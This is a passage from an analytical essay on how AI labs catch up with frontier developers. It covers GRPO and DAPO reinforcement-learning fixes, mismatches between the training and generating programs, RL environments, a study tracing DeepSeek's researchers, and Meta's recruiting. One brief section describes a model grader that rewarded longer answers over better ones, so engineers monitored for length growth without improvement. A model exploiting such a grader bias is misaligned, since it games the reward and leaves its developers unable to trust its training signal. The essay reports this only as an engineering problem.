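Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct answer's advantage would be 0.58 and the wrong one's −1.73, so the rarer result always counts for more. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

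GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of answers can change the model. It divides each token's new probability by its old one, and usually stops raising the probability once this ratio passes 1.2, or lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

### What DAPO added

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes work by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B base model. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. Yu and colleagues noted that other groups had run into similar trouble, and suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details. They made four changes and published their code and data.

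| Change, in the order they added it | Problem it corrects | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning gets a bad score for being long | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Answers become too alike | 38 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | The penalty for length is abrupt | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Bad long answers have too little effect | 42 |
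| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | Part of each batch teaches nothing | 50 |

The two length-related changes count as one technique. The grader had been giving the worst score to any answer that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was good up to that point. The team first removed this misleading signal by ignoring those answers. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

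The usual upper clipping limit, 1.2 times a token's previous probability, hardly restrains common tokens but holds back rare ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, while one with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012. The model therefore settled on a few ways of solving a problem, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 allowed the probabilities of rare tokens to increase more.

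GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts for a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer, and gibberish in a very long answer is barely penalized. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, but it made training more stable.

The last change brought the largest gain. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and those questions have zero advantage. The team therefore kept sampling until it had a full batch of questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

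Each figure depends on the order of the changes, so the last one might have been worth more or less than 8 points if the team had made it first. The combined effect is clearer, because with all the changes Yu and colleagues passed DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps, about two months after the R1 report. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the company had used the same fixes, but a competent team could evidently make up for whatever the report left out.

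Some of the work was preparing the data. Checking programs often misread formulas, so the team had a language model rewrite each problem to have a whole number as its answer. If the answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version asked for the sum of the three numbers in it, 19. Yu and colleagues also warn that changes they had good reason to think would help often did not work as expected, so they tracked the length, reward and variety of the answers throughout training. The paper includes charts of healthy training, which should help a newcomer more than the advice to monitor it.

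Three months later, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, reported a further problem with clipping. Rare words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but they tended to hit the limit after the first update and then contributed nothing to later ones. DAPO's higher limit did not help enough, because MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates from each batch. MiniMax's own method, CISPO, caps the weight of such tokens but never drops them. On the same Qwen base model, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

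MiniMax also found that a default setting could stop its model from learning. The optimizer divides each update by the usual size of the gradient (the signal for how to change a parameter) plus a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. Most of MiniMax's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, so the constant could shrink an update to about a millionth of its proper size. MiniMax lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵. A team that didn't know about this setting could spend weeks looking for the problem elsewhere.

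### ScaleRL and the ceiling of a recipe

A recipe that does well in a short run may do badly in a long one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which choices still help as compute grows. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

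R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the score after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 with B = 2 (the numbers are invented). The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.65 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first scores 0.35 and the second about 0.25, so a team that stopped there would choose the first. After 9,000 GPU-hours, the first has levelled off at 0.50 and the second has reached about 0.61.

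Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. Small batches looked better early on but fell behind later, and allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. Doing the last step of the model's calculation at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO also had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's method of updating the model. Other choices mostly affected speed. For example, letting some chips keep generating answers while others updated the model reduced idle time, so training reached a similar ceiling with less compute.

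The researchers' final recipe, ScaleRL, combines previously published methods. It had a higher performance ceiling than their reimplementations of the recipes from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Mistral and MiniMax. They then reversed one design choice at a time, using up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run, and found that most of the resulting versions reached nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe, though more slowly. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once everything else was in place, although it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

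The methods in these recipes partly make up for one another, so a team that lacks one can still get a similar result, though it may need more compute. This weakens the idea that one secret detail could keep a follower behind. Teams that lack most of the methods, like the groups that first tried plain GRPO, are much worse off.

The curve also predicted the longest run well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65 as the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of the recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. The type of curve researchers normally use for pretraining would have predicted a perfect score from the same data.

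However, this was a fairly easy test. The "small run" was the first part of the large one, and the prediction covered only a doubling of compute (or almost a tripling, for the mixture-of-experts model). OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. No frontier lab has said whether it can make predictions like that for RL, but a lab that could would need much less compute to reject bad recipes than Khatri and colleagues did.

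### Two programs that disagree about the same model

The precision fix in ScaleRL addresses a fault that has ruined many RL runs. A model has to write so many answers during RL that developers generate them with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and update the model with a different program. Both programs load the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the probabilities differ slightly.

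*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers" while answering a contest problem. The generating program and the training program agreed closely on most of these words. But after "states", the generating program rated "that" most likely, while the training program gave a probability of 56% to a colon and a line break.

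The usual RL calculation assumes that the model being updated is the one that generated the answers. When there is a mismatch, the training program updates its own version of the model using answers from a slightly different version, and the update may not carry over to the version that generates the next batch. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when the two programs matched exactly.

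To measure the damage from this mismatch, the researchers built a generating program that matched the training program bit for bit and compared it with ordinary vLLM. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters using each program and kept everything else the same. With vLLM, the model's score on the 2024 AIME reached 0.293, then began to decline after step 280 and fell to 0.067. With the matching program, it rose to 0.534.

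The fault is also hard to recognise. In another experiment, which trained a smaller model with GRPO, a standard measure of how far each update moves the model looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the model was already getting worse. An engineer relying on that measure would probably have blamed the data or the learning rate.

MiniMax ran into the mismatch while training MiniMax-M1, when the model's rewards stopped rising. The company had not seen the problem in smaller models with a more conventional design. Its engineers compared the two programs layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer. They switched that layer from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers in both programs, which raised the correlation between the programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

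Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the fault more generally that August and proposed a correction that does not require the programs to agree. It multiplies each token's effect on the model by

min(p_train / p_gen, C)

where p_train and p_gen are the probabilities from the training and generating programs, and C is a cap. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the training program gives it 0.2, the token counts half as much, because the generating program produces it twice as often as it should. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the token should count five times as much, but a cap of 2 keeps one unlikely token from dominating the update.

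In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (September 2025) reported that four of their runs at ByteDance had collapsed while they were teaching a Qwen model to use tools, and that the standard remedies had not worked. They recommended discarding whole answers on which the programs disagree too much.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, objected that such corrections add about 25% to the computation needed for training and leave the model tuned to the program that trains it, not the one that generates answers for users. They attributed the mismatch to the number format. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, covers a wide range of numbers but with low precision. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. BF16's range is useful in pretraining, but Qi and colleagues argue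 that RL needs it less and that switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code.

Large developers often generate answers in 8-bit formats to save time, so FP16 can't fully solve the problem. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that combining 8-bit generation with 16-bit training causes a larger mismatch as mixture-of-experts models grow, and recommended using 8 bits for both. In these models, a small rounding difference can also lead the router to pick a different expert. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy in which the generating program records which experts the router picked and the training program reuses them.

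The right fix for training-inference mismatch also depends on its cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) distinguishes mismatch caused by rounding differences from mismatch that arises when the generating program is still using old weights. The paper tests a correction that subtracts the average bias at each token. When the mismatch came from 8-bit rounding, a small model with this correction reached 46.5% on number puzzles, the same as with no mismatch. When it came from old weights, the model reached only 12.2% with the same correction, and adding correction weights like those of Yao and colleagues raised this to 32.0%. A fix copied from a paper may therefore fail in another team's system. The runs lasted only 40 steps and used very small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones.

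### Long tasks and the environments for them

By 2026, developers were using RL to teach models long tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Their reports describe different sequences of training stages. According to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general tasks. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on coding, images, reasoning and agent tasks together. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 ran RL separately for three specialities, trained one model on the results, and finished with another round of RL. Either the order matters little or nobody has yet established which order is best.

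The environments may matter more than the order. For MiniMax-M1, MiniMax built several thousand environments from public code on GitHub. Each contained a bug report, the faulty code and a set of tests, and the model earned a reward if its fix passed the tests. Building these environments is laborious, but a good engineer could do it from the description.

Grading is harder when a program cannot check the answer. *MiniMax-M1* describes using another model to grade such tasks, and reports that this grader scored long answers above better short ones. MiniMax tried to correct the bias before training by giving the grader more varied examples, but it often came back during RL. The engineers watched for answers that got longer without getting better, and recalibrated the grader whenever they saw this. The report does not give the measurements that led them to recalibrate, so another team would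 have to find its own.

Lambert argues that people who attribute Chinese labs' progress mainly to distillation, or training on American models' outputs, overlook how important environments have become. One of his reasons is that developers now use RL mostly in complex environments, where a model has to act and not just answer. Chinese labs can keep up on public tests if they can build or buy environments that resemble them. He expects open models to have more trouble in fields such as law, accounting and health care. Code is plentiful on the public web, but the data for these fields is more private, and building the environments takes specialists and often a connection to existing software.

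There is good evidence that distillation matters too. In figures collected by Epoch AI, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the AIME. With RL alone, a Qwen model of that size scored 47% in DeepSeek's experiment and 50% with DAPO. So for a smaller model on contest mathematics, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than RL alone. Epoch AI adds that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But it agrees with Lambert that distillation is unlikely to be enough for reasoning across many environments, where a model also has to learn from its own mistakes.

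It is less certain that followers buy the leading labs' environments later and more cheaply, as Lambert reported in April 2026. He visited several Chinese labs shortly afterwards, and *Lambert: Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), a summary of the essay he then wrote, lists building RL data instead of buying it as one way these labs differ from Western ones. Both could be true if the labs buy some environments and build others. Labs that build their own would depend less on environments the leaders bought earlier, but would need more know-how of their own.

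An environment that a lab can buy is also closer to equipment than to know-how. The know-how is in judging which environments will improve the model and whether the model is getting its rewards by doing the task as intended. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major gains of the preceding months to labs spending more compute on RL, and a follower with excellent environments would still have to pay for that compute.

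### The time and cost of rediscovery

In these cases, outsiders found a missing detail in about two or three months, and a published fix then spread in weeks. Yao and colleagues first posted their correction on 5 August 2025, and by 22 August they listed five public RL packages that had adopted it. Liu and colleagues published theirs on 17 September, and the widely used package VeRL included it by 13 October. Liu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek had adopted a version for DeepSeek-V3.2 by early December. Fully understanding the problem took much longer. More than a year after MiniMax's report, researchers were still explaining why the corrections sometimes fail.

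The experiments were cheap for a large developer. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, all the work behind ScaleRL would have cost about $1.2 million. A first test of one design choice took up to 4,000 GPU-hours, or $12,000, and ran for about two days on 80 chips. Yao and colleagues demonstrated the mismatch on 32 chips. ByteDance, Meta and MiniMax could easily afford the whole programme, while a university group could afford only a few such tests.

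A delay of two or three months is still a large part of a four-month lag. But followers can start experimenting before a frontier model is released, and several of them can look for the same detail at once.

The published cases also leave out any secret that outsiders have not found. If OpenAI or Anthropic has a much better way to train models on long tasks, no paper from a follower would reveal it. Open-weight developers took 4.8 or 6 months to match the first models of this kind, long enough for such a secret to have contributed to the delay.

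## DeepSeek: a leading team trained mostly in China

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the closest thing to a test of whether a team can catch up without having worked with people from a frontier lab. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money from the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023, and the company released its R1 model in January 2025.

Liang recruited mostly in China. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he described his staff as new graduates of top universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. He added that nobody on the team behind the DeepSeek-V2 model had returned from overseas. Two studies of the company's researchers support his general account, but not his claim about the V2 team.

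### How the studies traced DeepSeek's researchers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the names on DeepSeek's first five main papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. Papers usually list their authors' institutions, so an OpenAlex profile gives a rough history of where a person has worked or studied. Zegart and Johnston sorted the profiles by country and date, and counted someone as having returned if their papers came from China, then the United States, then China again.

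In June 2026, the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published Johnston and Zegart's update, which added the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
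| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The 80 people with US experience are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers who then leave, and that China also produces researchers who never needed to go to America.

The know-how explanation depends more on whether DeepSeek's researchers had worked at a frontier lab than on whether they had been to America. Of the 65 US institutions listed in the 2025 study, only Google runs a frontier lab, and one author had an affiliation there. Of the 49 people with US ties, 31 had them for only a year, mostly at universities. A year at an American university can teach someone how to do research and introduce them to people who later join OpenAI, but it would not normally include helping to run a training job on thousands of chips.

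The method would miss anyone who worked at a frontier lab without publishing, which has become more common as the labs have grown more secretive. It would also miss conversations, such as those EleutherAI's volunteers had with researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. Still, if DeepSeek had depended on many former frontier-lab employees, the publication records would probably show that a few of them had worked at one.

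### Mistakes in the records

OpenAlex has to decide which papers belong to which person, and Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet make this hard. DeepSeek's list of researchers and engineers for V4 includes two people called Yao Li and several identified only by initials, such as Z.F. Wu. Even a well-informed reader can confuse people who share a name. Sozai's *Yao Shunyu* explains that two prominent AI researchers have that name. One went from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, and the other from Anthropic to Google DeepMind.

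Some of the 2025 results look like mistakes of this kind. Zegart and Johnston classify Liang as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas the interviewer in ChinaTalk's translation contrasts his "local background" with the overseas careers of other fund managers. The list of US institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, several drug companies and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. OpenAlex probably attributed other people's papers to DeepSeek's staff, although a few of them may once have worked in medicine.

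The study also finds four authors who had apparently never studied or worked in China. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September report on a newer model, still lists three of them among its current researchers and engineers. Presumably these three do work in China and OpenAlex has not recorded it.

Combining two people in one profile adds institutions, so it can make someone who never left China appear to have spent time abroad, but it can't hide time someone did spend there. Splitting one person's papers between two profiles could hide a period abroad. On balance, the true share who never left may well be higher than 53.5%.

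Missing data matters more than in the first study. In 2025, 22 of the 223 authors (about 10%) had no known affiliation. In 2026, 85 of 356 (24%) had none. The share who never left China would be 41% if all 85 had been abroad and 65% if none had. The ten people with profiles but no affiliation in 2025 had published very little, which suggests they were junior. If the 85 are also junior, many are probably recent graduates of Chinese universities, which would again put the true share above 53.5%.

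The sample is a poor guide to how well America keeps its researchers. Anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company probably lives in China, so a study of such people will find that most of those who went abroad came back. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied Chinese AI researchers in America and found that most of the top ones were still staying. Historically, around 90% of Chinese students who came to America for doctorates stayed long term.

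Zegart and Johnston also use citation counts to argue that the DeepSeek team was more experienced than reporters had assumed. They cite a median of 501 for DeepSeek's most regular authors and 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. But this compares a selected core with a whole team, and the median for all DeepSeek's authors was 249. Citations also reflect how widely a researcher's papers are read and don't measure practical skills, such as rescuing a failing training run. DeepSeek's median more than doubled in a year, partly because its own 2025 papers became famous.

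### The 31 people on every paper

In 2025, Zegart and Johnston counted 31 people who appeared on all five papers, and called them the Key Team. Of the 28 whose affiliations they could find, 14 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and eight had a US affiliation. All 31 are credited on the V2 paper, which seems to conflict with Liang's claim that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. He may have been wrong or not counted short visits, or some of the foreign affiliations may belong to other people with the same names. The update again reports a Key Team of 31, now on all seven papers, ten of whom it reports never left China.

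The two groups of 31 cannot be exactly the same. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, yet one of the original 31 is missing from the author list in *DeepSeek-V4*. *DeepSeek-V4* also marks three more with asterisks as having left the company. The other 27 were still listed without an asterisk in September 2026, about 20 months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek has kept most of its core.

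These people had a lot of practice working together. The table gives estimates of the compute used in each of DeepSeek's main pretraining runs, based on six operations per token for each active parameter.

| Model | Paper | Parameters | Used for each token | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
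| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The first of these runs used two or three times as much compute as GPT-3. No later run used much more than three times as much as the one before, so the team never had to make a very large jump. It also tested its new attention method and mixture-of-experts design in V2 before using them in V3. DeepSeek reports that V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to be rolled back to an earlier copy of the model. Meta's engineers had to roll back many times when training their first model of GPT-3's size.

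This suggests how a team can acquire tacit knowledge without meeting anyone who has it. Collins's laser builders could not learn from articles alone, but they had few clues when a laser didn't work. A team training a model can see the loss after every batch and rehearse on smaller models, so with enough chips it can learn from its own mistakes. DeepSeek had the chips because High-Flyer owned 10,000 A100s, about ten times as many as Meta used for OPT-175B.

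It is harder to establish whether the 31 hold most of the know-how. In favour of that view, four people were core contributors to a coding model in June 2024, and all four were also core contributors to R1 and appear on every other paper. But Zegart and Johnston chose the 31 for appearing on every paper, not for their importance. One of the 31 was credited for data annotation as well as engineering, and by September 2026 DeepSeek listed two of the 31 under business and compliance. That criterion would also exclude someone who joined in late 2024 and solved the hardest problem in R1.

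DeepSeek's recent reports list authors alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. The compressed attention method in V2, which Moonshot later used in Kimi K2, came from a young researcher who was designing an alternative to the usual attention method. Liang formed a team around the idea, and the team took months to make it work. An author list would not distinguish the person who had the idea from those who wrote the code or cleaned the data.

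Departures would be better evidence, because if a few people held most of the know-how, DeepSeek should have struggled after losing them. One of the three who had left by the time of the V4 report was a core contributor to both the coding model and R1. The company has since released V4.1-Flash, which before its final training roughly matched V4 Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. DeepSeek could evidently carry on without him, but this is a weak test, because 27 of the original 31 remained and those who left had probably taught their colleagues much of what they knew.

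*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also suggests where the team spends its effort. DeepSeek writes that the final stages of training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in the data. It built automatic systems to generate tasks and environments for reinforcement learning, then used more of both. Deciding which tasks are worth generating requires judgement, but a team can develop that judgement by running many experiments.

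### China's supply of AI researchers

DeepSeek can recruit in China because so many AI researchers now train there. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports an analysis by The Economist of researchers who presented work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Half had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share who had begun in America fell from 20% to 12%. Nearly 70% of those with a first degree from a Chinese university were still in China, more than double the share in 2019. The Economist based the 2025 figures on a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

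Many AI researchers who trained in China work elsewhere. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a study in which 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, so the frontier labs also draw on this supply. A more relevant figure, from The Economist, is that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work in China.

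*China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. More scholars still arrived than left. This fits with Carnegie's finding, because America can keep most of the Chinese researchers it already has while attracting fewer new ones.

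Conference papers are a weak measure of the know-how that might explain the lag. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS in 2025, with Google second. OpenAI and Anthropic could employ the best trainers of large models and still rank low, because they publish little of their work. Writing a paper on a new method also takes different skills from keeping a training run going for three months. A large supply of graduates helps a company find people who learn quickly, but those people still need access to a large cluster to learn how to train large models.

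### Pay and returnees

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. This gap is weak evidence of how valuable frontier know-how is, because early-career researchers have had the least time to acquire it. The gap more likely reflects richer employers and a tighter American labour market. According to Stanford's index, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

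DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a meeting in 2026 that his staff generally don't work overtime, have no performance targets, and should spend no more than half their time on assigned work. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, took these remarks from a transcript obtained by Tencent's technology news service. Liang also called his employees very ordinary people. A founder's description of his own company calls for some caution, but turnover does look low. DeepSeek marked only ten of the roughly 270 researchers and engineers credited on V4 as having left. That undercounts departures, since anyone who left before working on V4 would not be on the list.

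People also move directly from the frontier labs to Chinese companies. The best-known recent example is the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. If Tencent's models improve quickly, his know-how may be part of the reason, but more chips or other recruits may also contribute.

Yao has seen AI work in both China and the West. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he said China was very quick to copy Western technology and sometimes improved on it, but had too few people willing to take risks on new approaches. He was unlikely to discuss OpenAI's secrets in public, so his silence about them is weak evidence that they don't matter. Still, his explanation resembles Cottier's view that DeepMind and Google were slow to train a model like GPT-3 because they lacked conviction more than skill.

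ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists Yao's fellow main speakers, who all led rival Chinese teams: Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI; Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot AI; and Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhipu organised the event with Tsinghua University. No study like Zegart and Johnston's has traced the people at these three companies, so it is unclear whether their staff have had more contact with frontier labs than DeepSeek's.

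The knowledge needed to come within a few months of the frontier is no longer rare. Moonshot, with a different team from DeepSeek's, now has the leading open-weight model, and Zhipu and Alibaba have both trained models close to the best. If this level of skill belongs to small teams, China has at least four of them, though they may have learned partly from each other's papers.

### Liang's argument and Lin's doubt

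Liang thinks secrecy protects a company only briefly. In the 2024 interview, he said that "even OpenAI's closed source approach can't prevent others from catching up". DeepSeek would therefore lose little by publishing its methods, and publishing would earn it respect and help it recruit. He saw its lasting advantage as a team that accumulates know-how through the work and learns to innovate. He added that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money. For example, anyone could in theory learn how Nvidia makes its chips, but a new team would need years to catch up with the next generation.

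This is an argument for the importance of tacit knowledge and against the importance of secret knowledge. If an experienced team is a lasting advantage, OpenAI should have one over DeepSeek, because its staff have been working on large models for longer, but DeepSeek's rise makes that advantage look fairly small. Liang was also speaking as an employer, and telling researchers that they are the company's most valuable asset is a good way to attract them even if it isn't true.

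He did put a number on what Chinese developers were missing in 2024. He estimated that the best of them needed twice as much compute as the world's leaders to get the same result, because of weaker model designs and training methods. They also used data half as efficiently, which meant another doubling:

2 × 2 = 4 times the compute

This is one of the few attempts by a follower to state the size of the know-how gap. It was a guess, since Liang could not see OpenAI's costs, and DeepSeek has published several more efficient designs since. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows how gaps in compute and efficiency multiply. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute and a quarter of its efficiency can do only a fortieth as much. Liang said money had never been the problem, but DeepSeek could not easily make up the difference by buying more chips because American export controls kept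 it from getting enough advanced ones.

Lin was less optimistic about overtaking the leaders. At the January conference, he put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years at "below 20 percent", and thought even 20% was very optimistic. Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Lin's explanation was compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research while Alibaba was stretched thin. Tang Jie told the same audience that the gap with American models might be widening.

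Liang said that others can catch up with any given method, and Lin said that they are unlikely to get ahead. Liang and Lin can both be right if the leaders keep finding new methods and the followers keep learning them a few months later. They disagree more about what a Chinese team would need in order to lead. On Liang's view, a team that learns to originate ideas could eventually do so, whereas on Lin's it would still need much more compute to find out which of its ideas work.

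Lin's explanation counts against the idea that Chinese teams mainly lack contact with the right people, since he was in a good position to notice if they did. His estimate doesn't show that know-how is unimportant, because some of what separates Alibaba from OpenAI may be know-how that OpenAI gained by using compute.

### How else DeepSeek could have learned

DeepSeek puts V4 Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning, although CAISI's tests suggested about eight months overall. By either estimate, a team with very little visible experience at frontier labs built a model only months behind theirs. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the tacit-knowledge explanation.

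Eighty people on the team have US experience, which is a substantial group, and they are the most cited. But nearly all the American institutions in the 2025 records are universities, hospitals and companies that have never trained a frontier model. Experience at these places may explain why DeepSeek is good at research, but it can't easily explain how the company learned to run a very large cluster, because few of them had one.

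DeepSeek also used other people's published work. By 2023 anyone could read how to build a transformer, how much data to use for a model of a given size, and what had gone wrong in Meta's OPT-175B run. DeepSeek's success therefore owed something to earlier openness. This does not make the tacit-knowledge explanation more convincing, because tacit knowledge is not much of a barrier to a team that can learn what it needs from papers and practice.

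A more serious complication is that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of closed models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that V4 came out amid a White House accusation that foreign entities, mostly Chinese, were trying on a large scale to extract capabilities from American models. Training on a stronger model's answers can give a team some of the results of the developer's know-how without the know-how itself. If DeepSeek did this extensively, its scores would overstate its team's skill.

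That objection applies much more to some of DeepSeek's achievements than to others. Millions of answers from ChatGPT could help a model write better code or solve harder problems, but an engineer could not learn from them how to divide a model with 671 billion parameters among thousands of chips, or how to stop values in its expert layers from growing out of control. The stable training of V3 is therefore fairly good evidence of skill, as are the company's new attention methods, which other developers have since adopted. Its results on reasoning and long tasks are weaker evidence because copied outputs could have contributed to them, even though DeepSeek also developed GRPO.

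DeepSeek may also have had informal help that doesn't appear in databases or author lists. For example, a friend at OpenAI could have saved the team weeks of experiments by mentioning that one approach had failed. But most good researchers in the field can get that kind of help, and if it was enough, followers don't need to hire a frontier team to come close to matching one.

Unpublished know-how could still be a barrier, though a weaker one. DeepSeek might have closed the last few months of the gap by hiring a dozen experienced people from OpenAI or Anthropic, or it might just have needed more chips. It has never had the chance to find out which, but Meta could afford both the people and the chips.

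## Meta and Thinking Machines Lab: teams hired from rivals

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to try to gain the kind of experience that DeepSeek had built up over several years. It gave them some of the world's largest chip clusters. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff earlier that year, had similar people but much less compute. If experienced hires bring enough know-how, both companies should have come close to the frontier within a training run or two. If compute matters more, Meta should have done much better than Thinking Machines.

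### Whom Meta hired and what it paid

Meta had been the best-known American developer of open-weight models, but by 2025 it was falling behind. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reaction to its Llama models as middling. In April 2025 critics also accused the company of training on test questions, which a Meta executive denied (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and in June Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Scale's Alexandr Wang.

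In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg named 11 other recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a voice start-up. Between them they had worked on most stages of making a model. Trapit Bansal had helped develop the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models, Shengjia Zhao had led work on synthetic data there, and Joel Pobar had worked at Anthropic on running models efficiently. Jack Rae had led DeepMind's Gopher project, whose model outperformed GPT-3, and later led pretraining for Gemini. Three more researchers, all specialists in computer vision, joined from OpenAI's Zurich office at about the same time.

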